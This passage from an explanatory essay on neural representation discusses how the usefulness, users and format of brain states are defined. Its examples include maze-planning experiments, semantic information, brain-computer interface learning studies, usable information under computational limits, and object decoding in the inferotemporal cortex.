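π_c is the best plan for a maze that contains only the obstacles in c. U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real maze, and C(c) is the number of obstacles in c. Each step lowers the utility by 1, so an obstacle is worth including only if it saves more than one step. This is the decision-theoretic value of information with a penalty for complexity.

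In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model divided the 84 obstacles into those worth including and those not. The ratings followed this division, and the effect was large by the usual convention (w = 0.52).

To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their route, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some of the important obstacles were far from the best path. They then asked 78 people which of two positions an obstacle had occupied, and the model again predicted what they remembered. Two control groups took the same memory test without having planned anything. One had looked at the mazes during an unrelated task, and the other had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still explained part of the planners' memory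 after the researchers allowed for the results of both groups.

In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and they tended to uncover the ones that the model picked out. Ho and colleagues also tested ten other predictors, including distance from the path and several standard accounts of planning. Their model was the most or second most important predictor in each of the nine sets of measurements.

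These results are good evidence that people's awareness follows usefulness, but they don't explain how people find the useful obstacles. The model finds them by planning with every possible subset of the obstacles. With seven obstacles there are 128 subsets, so this takes far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues present the model as a standard of good performance and leave open how people actually do it.

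*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person starts with an almost empty scene, imagines moving one step at a time, and adds an obstacle only when the imagined path is about to hit it. The person then tends to forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the two experiments with hidden obstacles, their model's predictions correlated with what people uncovered at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier model. On a memory test the two models were nearly tied, at 0.95 and 0.93.

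A different task distinguished the two models more clearly. Participants looked at a ball above an array of bumpers and predicted which of five buckets it would land in. Some bumpers deflected the ball without changing the bucket, so under the earlier model they were not worth representing. Others could change the bucket, but the ball hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and the earlier model's at −0.65.

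People seem to reach the answer by imagining the ball's path, and a bumper that doesn't affect the answer can still be useful for imagining that path. So whether information is useful depends on the method as well as the goal.

Attention also limits how well people can select useful information. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from Ho and colleagues and reported a new experiment with eye tracking. People were more aware of an obstacle when they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, even after controlling for how useful the obstacle was. Averaging each obstacle's usefulness with that of its neighbours, as if attention were a spotlight about three squares wide, improved the model's predictions in all three data sets. The improvement disappeared in mazes where most of the useful obstacles were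 on one side.

Including a useless obstacle did little harm, since participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds and with few wasted moves. They were even faster on trials where their awareness deviated more from the original model. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that the maze's layout affects both speed and awareness, but they regard this explanation as unfinished. The results still count against any simple claim that the most economical representation gives the best performance.

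### Changing the task, the body or the time

The same activity can be described in several ways, and the value of a state can depend on the description. Wall texture doesn't affect which turns a rat should take to cross a maze, but it could matter if the task is to find food, because the rat could climb out and look elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that finding food could itself be a special case of surviving, or of keeping the body in a stable condition. The broader the description, the more kinds of information could matter.

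Some machine learning researchers look for states that keep as much information about the input as possible in a form that suits many tasks, to avoid choosing one. Baker and colleagues think this approach will have limited application until someone develops a general mathematical theory of collections of tasks.

An agent's body also affects which information is useful. To get a robot across rough ground, an engineer could give it sensors and a program that adjusts each step to the terrain, or legs that cope with any terrain it will meet. With such legs, the best command is the same on gravel as on grass, so a state that distinguishes them doesn't help the robot choose commands. The terrain still affects the robot, but its legs deal with the differences. Similarly, a robot bolted to the floor doesn't need to keep track of where it is.

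Information that is useless now can still have value if it might be useful later. Suppose that state A doesn't help a rat today, but there is a one in ten chance that the rat will have to choose between climbing and the other exit tomorrow, in the same maze. If the rat can remember the texture, A is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 today. Learning a maze therefore favours information about the overall layout that solving it once wouldn't require. Baker and colleagues also cite proposals that random variation in neural activity helps animals to learn. Such variation may not improve today's performance, but it lets the brain discover which changes improve the result.

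Imagined routes in the hippocampus may help an animal plan and learn, but the formula for V(r) has trouble accounting for this. If the brain generates a route entirely from what it has already stored, the route adds no information about the maze. An ideal decision-maker with the same memories would already have worked out all their consequences, so it would gain nothing from imagining the route.

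Real animals have not worked out all the consequences of what they know. A rat may have learned two corridors separately without realizing that one leads to the other, and imagining the trip could establish the connection before the rat needs it. On this interpretation, the benefit comes from computation. The value formula measures what new information is worth to a perfect reasoner, so a complete account of usefulness would also have to include what an imperfect reasoner gains by thinking.

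### Practical and epistemic value

So far, usefulness has meant helping an agent get what it wants. Philosophers are often more interested in knowledge, and Baker and colleagues describe a separate, epistemic kind of usefulness. A state has epistemic value if its content can be true or false, is in fact true, and fits with other things the agent knows. For example, learning a new word adds more to someone's knowledge if they speak the language it belongs to.

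The two kinds of value can conflict. Baker and colleagues use the example of a state with the content "a predator is nearby". An animal loses little by running from a harmless noise, but it may die if it fails to run from a predator. The animal may therefore do better with a state that is often wrong, as long as its errors are mostly false alarms.

Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles, of which 50 come from predators. Running away costs 1 unit and ignoring a predator costs 50. Compare two possible alarm states:

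| | Cautious alarm | Accurate alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Predators detected | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 285 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| Total errors | 286 | 48 |
| Total cost | 384 | 578 |

The cautious alarm makes nearly six times as many errors as the other alarm, but the animal's total loss is a third lower. Both alarms are better than always running, which gives a loss of 1,000, or never running, which gives a loss of 2,500.

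But this doesn't prove that animals need false beliefs. If the alarm state means "there is a serious chance of a predator", most of the 285 false alarms are not errors. An animal could accurately estimate a 15% chance of a predator and still run, because being caught is so much worse than running needlessly that it should run whenever the chance is above 2%. Practical and epistemic value conflict only if the state means "a predator is nearby", and the animal's running away is consistent with either meaning.

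### Survival as the source of goals

In all these examples, someone other than the animal wrote down the payoffs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that information defined this way is meaningful to the scientist who assigns the goal, but not necessarily to the system. They propose starting instead from the fact that living things already keep themselves in existence. They also want a definition that doesn't depend on the system's past, so they avoid deriving goals from natural selection.

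Their definition works by comparing what happens to a system with what would have happened if its information had been scrambled. The steps are as follows:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time.
2. Choose a measure of how well the system continues to exist, called its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because living things have to stay within a small set of the states that their matter could be in.
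3. Scramble the statistical dependence between the system and the environment, let events take their course, and see how much viability falls. The fall is the value of the information.
4. Find the smallest amount of information that the system could keep without any change in viability. This is the amount of meaningful, or "semantic", information.

A rock has almost no meaningful information about its surroundings. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would crumble no faster over the next year. A hurricane also has little, since it would be in a similar condition an hour later if we moved it to another stretch of warm ocean. But a bird that hides food for the winter remembers where the food is. If we moved such birds to random places, more of them would die, so their memories contain meaningful information.

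Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculated how much of a simple simulated agent's information is meaningful. Food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits of information. But it can eat food up to one place away, so it makes no difference which of the three middle places contains the food. The agent needs to distinguish only "far left", "far right" and "within reach", which takes 1.37 bits. About 60% of its information is therefore meaningful.

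The result resembles a minimal sufficient state, except that the goal is survival rather than a task a researcher has chosen. Unlike the decision-theoretic value of information, this value can be negative. For example, bacteria that could sense food but swam away from it would survive longer if we scrambled their information about the food.

*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the definition to simulated foragers whose sensors indicate where resources are. Making the sensors slightly worse had little effect on how long the foragers lived, but once the information fell below a threshold, each further loss shortened their lives. The same pattern appeared with other foraging strategies and other measures of viability.

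Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that someone still has to decide where the system ends, how to measure viability, how to scramble the information and how long to wait. For example, the bird's memory of its hidden food does nothing for its survival over the next minute but helps it a great deal over the next year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making some of these choices automatically, by finding the system boundary and time period that maximise the amount of meaningful information. This would reduce the observer's role, but someone would still have to decide that meaningful information should be maximised.

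Survival is also too narrow a goal to cover everything animals do. In some species of spider, the female often eats the male after mating. A scent that leads a male to such a female shortens his life, so its value measured by survival would be negative, although most biologists would call it useful to him. We could replace survival with reproduction, but then the goal would no longer be the system's own survival.

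The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell starts from a similar idea but without the mathematics. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Mitchell thinks neuroscientists should stop trying to match neural firing with content and begin with relations between an organism and its surroundings that are good or bad for its survival. Whether a brain represents something then becomes a question about adaptive behaviour, learning and evolution, which biologists already have methods for studying.

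Mitchell connects this with the "umwelt", a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal experiences it, which includes only what the animal can detect and cares about. Stephen Downes, a Canadian commentator on education, replies that this kind of relevance may be necessary for an umwelt but isn't sufficient. Downes also doubts that neuroscience needs the idea that neural activity is about anything.

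Mitchell's proposal explains why some information matters to an animal. It is less helpful for deciding which of several possible things a neural state represents. For example, food is good for a frog, but so is whatever reliably accompanies food, and the benefit alone doesn't determine which of them the state is about.

### The observer's choice of task

If usefulness depends on the task a researcher chooses, it might seem to reveal more about the researcher than about the brain. Baker and colleagues largely accept this. They write that thinking of representations as useful gives no way to settle disagreements about which tasks, or which descriptions of them, should inform our understanding of a system.

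Part of the objection is harmless. State A is worth 0.5 for choosing the way out whether or not any researcher is interested in exits. The claim that A is useful is incomplete until someone names a task, and then it is true or false.

The more serious suggestion is that only the researcher's interests determine which task an animal is engaged in. Experiments can often test this. If a rat that has just eaten a large meal stops running to the arm with food, food was probably its goal. If it keeps running there, it may be exploring or acting out of habit. In the laboratory, the experimenter also controls what earns a reward, so that part is not a matter of interpretation, although the animal may have other goals.

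An agent's behaviour depends on what it notices as well as what it wants, so behaviour alone can leave its goal uncertain. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the model of Ho and colleagues to infer from people's behaviour which details they ignored. One of its examples is a bias to ignore ice. A driver who doesn't slow down for ice might not have taken it into account, or might not mind the risk. We need further evidence to tell which, such as what the driver does after a warning.

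Researchers can also make comparisons without knowing the exact task. Blackwell's theorem implies that A is at least as useful as C for any goal the rat could have. However, *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that this standard is so demanding that it leaves many pairs of signals unranked. We can rank more of them by considering a narrower class of tasks. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an ordering, due to the statistician Erich Lehmann, for tasks in which both situations and actions have a natural order and higher actions work better in higher situations. Deciding how far to run from a predator is roughly such a task, since greater danger justifies a longer run. A researcher who knows only that the animal's tasks have this form can sometimes tell which of two states is more useful, without knowing how much the animal values safety or rest.

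An ordering of this kind cannot rank A against B if the class includes both choosing the arm with food and choosing the way out. To say which state is more useful to the rat, we need evidence about which choice it is trying to make, or how often it has to make each one.

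## Who the user of a representation is

A claim that a state is useful or usable is incomplete until someone specifies the user. When a rat chooses between two arms of a maze, the rat is the most obvious user of its internal state, but the neurons that start its run also take up that state, as does a researcher who records it. Baker and colleagues suggest starting from a task and looking for whatever takes up the state to perform it. The user may then be the whole agent, a part of it, or someone or something outside it.

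### The whole agent and its parts

When we say that a mouse uses an internal map of its surroundings to find its way to food, the mouse is the user. This description connects the map to the mouse's goal and leaves out the steps in between. It suits a researcher who is more interested in what the map contributes to the mouse's success than in the mechanism.

A part of the agent is the user when it has its own subtask. Suppose someone sees a friend and waves. In a simplified account that Baker and colleagues use, one brain area detects a face, another recognises whose face it is, and the motor cortex organises the wave. Each area uses the output of the one before, as does each layer in an artificial network that recognises objects.

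The content of a state can depend on which user we choose. In the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, mice licked early when light activated the place cells for the reward zone. For the mouse, which is trying to get sugar water, the natural content is "I am in the reward zone". For a later area that only starts the licking, "lick now" might be enough. The usable format can differ too, because an area that receives input from only some of the place cells can't use the information in the others.

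Internal users can be hard to identify. A group of neurons often contributes to many tasks and often shares a task with many other groups. If the same neurons both detected a face and recognised it, there might be no separate process that used the result of the detection.

### Outsiders

Some birds pretend to be injured to lure a predator away from their young. The predator's brain enters a state with the content "injured prey", and the predator gives chase. Baker and colleagues count the bird as a user of this state because the state helps achieve the bird's goal. Treating the bird rather than the predator as the user changes the state's usefulness, since the state makes the predator miss a meal but may save the bird's young. The content and format stay the same, because the trick works only if the predator's own brain treats the state as a sign of easy prey. The bird is an unusual user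 because it causes the state and benefits from the result but never reads the state.

A login system that identifies people by their brain activity is a clearer case of a new user changing the content. Electrodes on the scalp record a pattern that, within the brain, might be about a picture the person is looking at. The login system uses the pattern as a signature, so its content for the system is the person's identity. The relevant format also changes, because a good signature differs between people and stays the same for one person. Any variation that depends on the picture is therefore noise to the login system, although the person's brain may need it.

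A baby's distress is harder to classify. For the baby, the internal state represents its own discomfort. Baker and colleagues argue that within the larger system of baby and parents, the same state represents a need for someone to help. But the parents have no access to the baby's neural activity. They hear a cry, which has a different format and is arguably a second representation caused by the first. The need for help is also more closely related to the baby's state than a login is to brain activity. If babies evolved to cry because crying brings help, "I need help" may have been part of the state's content from the start.

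Scientists are outside users too, but they usually try to describe what a state does for the animal, so they often use only decoders that a brain could implement. Some critics object that describing the brain in terms of computation and representation still imposes the scientist's perspective on it. In other cases, scientists openly assign their own content to a measurement. For example, researchers use the blood oxygen level measured by a brain scanner as a sign of neural activity, whatever the neurons represent and whether or not the oxygen level represents anything to the brain.

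### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface converts neural activity into commands for a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm. The engineer who builds one needs activity that carries the right information in a form that a computer can decode, whether or not the brain uses it. Baker and colleagues suggest that neural activity could be ideal for this purpose if it varies with an intended movement but doesn't drive any muscle.

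*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man with a spinal cord injury who types through such an interface. He cannot move his fingers, but the system distinguishes 30 finger movements, three for each finger, and a language model helps turn them into text. With practice his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, while decoding accuracy remained stable. The user of the signals is now the computer instead of his muscles, which the signals no longer reach, but their content, roughly "move this finger this way", seems to have stayed the same.

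The brain's existing patterns of activity can also limit an interface. In *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, a woman used an interface that sometimes confused one finger with another, partly because of how her brain's patterns for the fingers were arranged. She seemed to know which fingers it confused, but the patterns did not become more distinct over several weeks. She received feedback only after each attempt, which may have given her little opportunity to learn.

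Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested such limits directly. Two monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets using activity from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. The signals on some electrodes tended to rise together, while others tended to move in opposite directions. Each day the researchers used these tendencies to summarise the activity with ten numbers. The "intrinsic manifold" is their name for the range of activity that the ten numbers can describe. The computer converted the neural activity into the ten numbers, and then into the velocity of the cursor.

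Once a monkey had good control of the cursor, the researchers changed one of the two steps. In some sessions they shuffled the ten numbers before calculating the velocity, so familiar patterns moved the cursor in unfamiliar ways. In other sessions they shuffled the electrodes before calculating the ten numbers, so the monkey could regain control only by producing patterns outside its usual range. Both changes initially impaired performance about equally, and the monkey then had 400 or 600 trials to adapt.

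The monkeys generally regained good control in the 42 analysed sessions that required only familiar patterns, but their performance remained poor in the 54 that required new ones. The difference was significant in both monkeys (P < 10⁻⁶ in one and P < 10⁻³ in the other). When the researchers restored the original settings, performance dipped briefly after the sessions with familiar patterns but not after the others. The dip was a sign that the monkeys had learned something they now had to undo. Sadtler and colleagues also checked that the new patterns did not require larger changes in the activity of individual units.

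Even within the familiar range, the monkeys did not find the best solution. *Learning by neural reassociation* (Golub, Sadtler and colleagues, 2018) analysed 48 experiments of the easier kind in three monkeys. In one, the monkey at first hit every target, in 0.88 seconds on average. Just after the change it hit 18% of them, and those took 3.73 seconds. With practice it hit all of them again but still took 1.88 seconds.

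The monkeys kept nearly the same set of activity patterns and associated them with different movements. A pattern that a monkey had produced to move the cursor left was one it might now produce to move the cursor up. A monkey could have regained more speed by expanding its activity along the dimensions that now controlled the cursor. Golub and colleagues found slight signs of this more effective strategy, but the monkeys improved mainly by aiming better, not by moving the cursor faster. Motivation might explain part of the result, since a monkey that hits every target already gets its juice on every trial.

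According to Carnegie Mellon University, a later experiment found a similar limit on the order of the patterns. The animals could not reverse a natural sequence of activity, even when they could see what was required and would be rewarded for it. But not all these limits are permanent. With several days of practice, monkeys have learned to control a cursor with patterns outside the original range, as Sadtler and colleagues had suggested they might.

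Baker and colleagues infer that an engineer may have to care about actual use. The patterns that work best are well established, presumably because they already have important effects in the brain. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. They show that monkeys find some patterns hard to produce quickly, which Sadtler and colleagues attribute to the wiring of the network. Wiring could limit the available patterns whether or not anything downstream uses them.

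### The little person in the head

A theory of representation assumes the understanding it is meant to explain if its user is someone who looks at a representation and understands it, as the word "user" suggests. Suppose a pattern in the brain represents a tiger only because something in the head inspects the pattern and recognises a tiger. This inner observer, traditionally called a homunculus ("little person"), would need a representation of its own, with a smaller observer to inspect that one, and so on without end.

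Baker and colleagues reply that a user need only be the process or entity that receives a state and performs the task in question. Philosophers call this kind of definition deflationary because it removes the more ambitious assumptions from a word. Under this definition, the neurons that make a frog's tongue shoot out are users of an earlier visual state, even if they have no understanding of flies.

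Treating a later part of the system as the user stops the regress of inner observers only if that part's task is simpler than the ability we want to explain. If we explain how someone recognises a face by saying that a later brain area recognises the face in an earlier area's output, we still have to explain how the later area recognises it. If the later area just adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough, we can explain what it does without another observer.

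### Too many users

Under such a broad definition, blood vessels in the brain seem to qualify as users of neural firing. When neurons become more active, the local blood vessels widen and bring them more oxygen. The firing feeds into this process, which performs a task, so the firing would represent a need for oxygen to the vessels. Few neuroscientists would want to count this as neural representation.

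According to Sprevak and Fallon, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that the evidence for a neural representation should depend on how higher-level computations "consume" the state. They think neuroscientists can often explain the same results by treating the state as just a link in a causal chain. This stricter standard would probably exclude the blood vessels, but many users would remain, since one brain area usually sends signals to several others.

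Baker and colleagues accept that a state can have many users, and much of the time this is harmless. A pattern of brain activity can represent a picture for the brain and a person's identity for a login system without contradiction, just as a tree can be to the left of one person and to the right of another. The difficulty is greater when the users belong to the same animal and are involved in the same behaviour. Suppose a mouse licks before it reaches the reward zone. Whether it is mistaken about where it is seems to depend on which user of its place cells' activity we consider. If the content for one user is "I am in the reward zone", the mouse has a false representation of its position, but if the content for another is "lick now", the activity is an instruction, which can be inappropriate but not false.

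Philosophers who base content on a state's consumer, as Ruth Millikan does, therefore have to say which consumers count. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which Rupert (2021) discusses, ties content to the tasks that a system performs robustly, meaning across a range of circumstances. This gives a reason to set the login system aside, because identifying someone to a computer is not a task that a brain reliably performs. The account helps less with the mouse, because the mouse reliably gets to the reward using circuits that reliably start the licking.

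Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea's account arrives at one definite content only by appealing to practical considerations. She doesn't regard this as a defect, because she thinks explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need content. On her view, we could describe the whole causal process from the place cells to the tongue and then choose whichever content makes it easiest to follow. This removes the problem of too many contents, but it also means that "the mouse thought it had arrived" is a helpful way of talking rather than something the experiment could discover.

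### Agents and unity of purpose

If the user is the whole agent, the system has to be enough of an agent to have purposes of its own. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues, mainly about AI systems, that this requires the agent's goals to fit together to some degree, and that an account of agency should include the mechanisms that make them fit together.

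Instrumentalists about representation hold that a system has certain beliefs and goals if attributing them makes sense of its behaviour. They have to consider the behaviour as a whole, so coherence is built into the attribution. Realists hold that representations are real internal states, and they usually identify them one at a time. This method doesn't guarantee that the states will form a sensible set of goals, so Shea thinks realists need to add coherence as a separate requirement when they explain agency.

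In *Representation and Agency*, Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also to keep the respect of friends. Someone who sacrificed respect for food at one moment and food for respect the next might achieve neither goal, however cleverly they pursued each one. An agent therefore needs a fairly stable way of weighing its goals against each other. This becomes more important as planning becomes more sophisticated, because the system has more ways to undermine one of its actions with another.

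Sprevak and Fallon take the argument to mean that calling a system an agent limits which representations we can attribute to it, and that realists should perhaps attribute them as a set. Suppose we say that a rat is an agent, that one of its states represents the food as being on the left, and that another represents it as being on the right. We should then expect to find some process that resolves the conflict. If there is none, we may have misidentified one of the contents, or the rat may be less unified than we assumed.

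Shea's own claim is narrower, since he accepts that realists need not make coherence a condition for having representations. A system with conflicting states could still have representations but would be less of an agent. He treats agency as a matter of degree and notes that people are often substantially incoherent, so a conflict between two proposed contents is a reason to re-examine both but doesn't prove either wrong. Coherence also doesn't always determine which content is correct. A mouse could weigh food against safety consistently whether its place cells' activity meant "I am in the reward zone" or "lick now".

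## Format as what a limited reader can extract

A user must extract the information in a state before acting on it. How hard that is depends on how the state arranges the information, so it can differ greatly between two states that carry exactly the same information.

### Explicit information

XXXVII, 37 and 100101 all stand for thirty-seven, in Roman, Arabic and binary numerals. Anyone who knows the three systems can work out the number from any of them, but Marr (1982) pointed out that the systems are good for different things. An Arabic numeral splits a number into powers of ten, and a binary numeral splits it into powers of two. In Arabic numerals, 1,000 is easy to recognize as a power of ten because it is a 1 followed by zeros, but 1,024 is hard to recognize as a power of two. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 1,024 is 10000000000, so the power of two is the easier one to recognize.

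Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. Any such system pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. For example, multiplication is easy with Arabic or binary numerals but very awkward with Roman ones. Marr thought this was a key reason the Romans did not develop mathematics as Arabic cultures later did. That is debatable, since the Romans could represent numbers with counters on a board that had columns for ones, tens and hundreds, calculate with those, and write the result in numerals.

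Changing the format takes extra work, which Marr illustrated with a problem in computer engineering. Electronic circuits work best in binary, but people enter numbers in base ten and want the answers in base ten. An engineer can have the machine convert the numbers to binary and back, or build less efficient circuits that work in base ten throughout. At the time, most general-purpose computers converted, while pocket calculators and business computers usually did not. Converting makes more sense when there is a lot of arithmetic to do before converting back.

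These examples rely on an intuitive idea of "explicit", which Kirsh (1990) tried to make precise in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*. On what Kirsh calls the structural view, information is explicit if it is on the surface of the representation, like a word on a page. Kirsh favoured the process view, on which information is explicit if the system can get at it quickly, and proposed that information is explicit when a system can extract it in constant time, meaning the time doesn't grow with the size of the structure it has to search. For example, a reader can tell whether a binary number is even from its last digit, however long the numeral is, but has to take account of every digit to tell whether the number is divisible by three.

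The constant-time rule is very strict. A longer sentence takes longer to read, so the rule would exclude nearly all written language, which most people consider the best example of explicit information. Even Marr's power-of-ten example fails if the reader checks one digit at a time, although it might pass if the reader can take in the whole numeral at a glance.

Kirsh avoids this problem by treating explicitness as a matter of degree, measured by how much computation a particular creature must do to extract the information. The numeral "5" encodes five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3,125", which is more explicit than "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125". Someone who has memorised the powers of five could answer all three immediately, so the measure depends on the reader as well as the symbols. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats explicitness as a matter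 of degree, but keeps a structural requirement.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, added the reader to information theory. In their framework, a reader is a rule that takes a state r and assigns a probability to each possible value of a feature s. Its loss is −log2 of the probability it assigned to the correct value. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

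The researcher then chooses a family V of allowed readers, such as all linear ones. H_V(s|r) is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve when it has the state, and H_V(s) is the lowest it can achieve without the state. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(r→s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r)

Xu and colleagues require the family to include readers that ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. It is zero when the state and the feature are independent. If the family includes every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

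If the family of readers instead consists of linear regressions that assume a fixed amount of normally distributed error, usable information is the variance in the feature that the best regression explains. Neuroscientists who report how much variance a linear decoder explains are therefore measuring a kind of usable information.

A decoder's failure reveals little about mutual information, but it is a finding about the format, because the definition of usable information includes the decoder's limitations. The researcher still needs enough data to find the best reader in the family. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate of usable information becomes reliable as the sample grows. For a family that isn't too complex, four times as much data typically halves the guaranteed margin of error. More flexible families need more data because a flexible reader can fit chance patterns in the sample.

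Unlike mutual information, usable information can differ depending on which variable is predicted from the other. For example, the product of two large primes contains all the information about which primes they were. But multiplying is much easier than factoring, so a reader with limited time can predict the product from the primes far better than the primes from the product.

### Two units and an exclusive-or

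Suppose a state consists of two units, r1 and r2, each either active (1) or inactive (0), with all four patterns equally common. The feature s is true if exactly one unit is active and false otherwise (the exclusive-or of r1 and r2). The state completely determines s, which is equally likely to be true or false, so the state carries 1 bit of information about s.

Now restrict the reader to logistic regression, the usual linear method for predicting a yes-or-no feature. It computes a weighted sum

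z = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + b

and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). The higher z is, the more confident it is that exactly one unit is active.

The best such reader gains 0 bits. When exactly one unit is active, z is either w1 + b or w2 + b. When neither or both are active, z is either b or w1 + w2 + b. Both pairs add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, so the average of z is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. The loss curve is convex, so spreading the values of z around their average can only increase the expected loss. The reader therefore can't do better than z = 0, which gives a probability of 50% every time. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the state.

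A linear rule can still give the right answer 75% of the time. The rule "say yes if at least one unit is active" is wrong only when both are. But a logistic reader that follows this rule gives its one wrong answer a very high probability. With weights of 2 and b = −1, it gives the right answer a probability of 73% for three of the patterns, for a loss of 0.45 bits each. When both units are active, z is 3, so it gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%, for a loss of 4.4 bits. The average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

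A slightly different family of readers would give a different result. Suppose the reader applies the 75% rule and then assigns a suitable probability to each of its two answers. "No" is always correct and "yes" is correct two times out of three, so this reader gains 0.31 bits. An experimenter who reports only that a linear decoder was right 75% of the time, or only that it gained 0 bits, could therefore mislead someone who doesn't know which family and score the experimenter chose.

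In the final case, a third unit, r3, computes the product r1·r2 and so is active only when both of the others are. The sum r1 + r2 − 2·r3 is 1 when exactly one of the original units is active and 0 otherwise. A logistic reader can now separate the two answers. With larger and larger weights, it can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so its gain is 1 bit.

| Allowed reader | Usable information in r1 and r2 | Usable information after adding r3 |
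|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear threshold with a probability for each verdict | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Any reader at all | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Processing has increased the usable information without violating the data processing inequality, which concerns mutual information. The bottom row of the table shows that mutual information is 1 bit both before and after. An unlimited reader could have worked out the third unit's value from the other two. Xu and colleagues describe computation as creating usable information, while *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to collections of text, says that a computed feature only makes existing information more usable. Both describe the same fact. Processing helps a reader that couldn't have done it itself. If the allowed readers could already multiply r1 by r2, adding r3 wouldn't help them.

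*Data Checklist* compares this with language processing, where it is easier to learn from embeddings (the lists of numbers a trained network uses to encode words) than from counts of short word sequences. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a state may have high total information but low usable information if it encodes a feature in a highly nonlinear way. The exclusive-or is the extreme case, because neither unit alone carries any information about the feature.

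### From the retina to the temporal cortex

The visual system has a similar problem on a much larger scale. If a face moves a little to one side, turns or comes closer, the pattern of activity in the retina changes a great deal, while two different faces in the same position can produce similar patterns. A weighted sum of retinal activity can't separate one face from all the others across so many views. The later stages of vision rearrange the signals until a weighted sum can, a process DiCarlo and Cox called untangling.

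*Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005) measured how easily information about objects can be read at the end of this process. Two monkeys looked at 77 greyscale pictures of objects from eight groups, including faces, foods, vehicles and toys, while the researchers recorded from more than 300 sites in the inferotemporal cortex. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each group, using the number of nerve impulses at each site between 100 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The classifier with the highest output determined the predicted group.

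With 256 sites, the classifiers identified the group on 94% of new presentations, where chance was 12.5%. A similar set of 77 classifiers identified the individual object 72% of the time, where chance was 1.3%. The information was also available quickly. A 12.5-millisecond window, about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared, was enough to identify the group 70% of the time, although each site produced an average of only 0.18 impulses in that window.

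These results alone don't show that the brain has untangled anything, because an early visual area can also distinguish 77 fixed pictures. In the more important test, which used 71 additional sites, Hung and colleagues trained the classifiers on each object at one size and position, then tested them with the object larger, smaller or further to the side. Performance fell by less than 10%. They report that a readout from the primary visual cortex would not generalise across positions in this way.

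In another control, the researchers replaced the eight natural groups with arbitrary sets of objects. The classifiers did substantially worse, so the neurons' responses to related objects were already similar. With more than 64 sites, more complex classifiers did no better than linear ones. This suggests that, at least for these pictures, little of the information about objects was in a form that only a nonlinear reader could use.

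Hung and colleagues recorded most sites at different times and combined them as if they were independent. This is a weakness because neurons that fire together often share random fluctuations, which can make a reader's task easier or harder. The pictures were also fairly simple.

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, used harder images. They made 5,760 images by placing 64 three-dimensional objects, from eight categories such as animals, chairs and planes, on photographs of unrelated scenes and varying each object's position, size and angle. They recorded from 126 sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, and from more sites in the inferotemporal cortex.

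Hong and colleagues found, as expected, that linear decoders could read an object's category better from the inferotemporal cortex than from V4. But the same was true of every other property they measured, including the object's position, size, pose, perimeter and ratio of height to width. Decoders reading from the inferotemporal cortex ultimately matched human performance, and their pattern of success across tasks was more like people's than that of decoders reading from V4.

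This was unexpected for position because many researchers had assumed that the inferotemporal cortex discards an object's position in order to recognise it anywhere. Hung and colleagues had already decoded position and size there, at least coarsely. Hong and colleagues also trained an artificial network only to categorise objects, and the objects' positions became easier to read from the network as its categorisation improved. Lecture slides from Stanford University call this unexpected, since the aim of the training was to make the network discard position.

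Marr's trade-off can therefore be less severe for a large population of neurons than for a numeral. A numeral has only a few digits, so making one property obvious tends to hide another. Thousands of neurons can make many properties linearly readable at once, and the information that becomes harder to extract may rarely be useful, such as the exact brightness of each point in the image.

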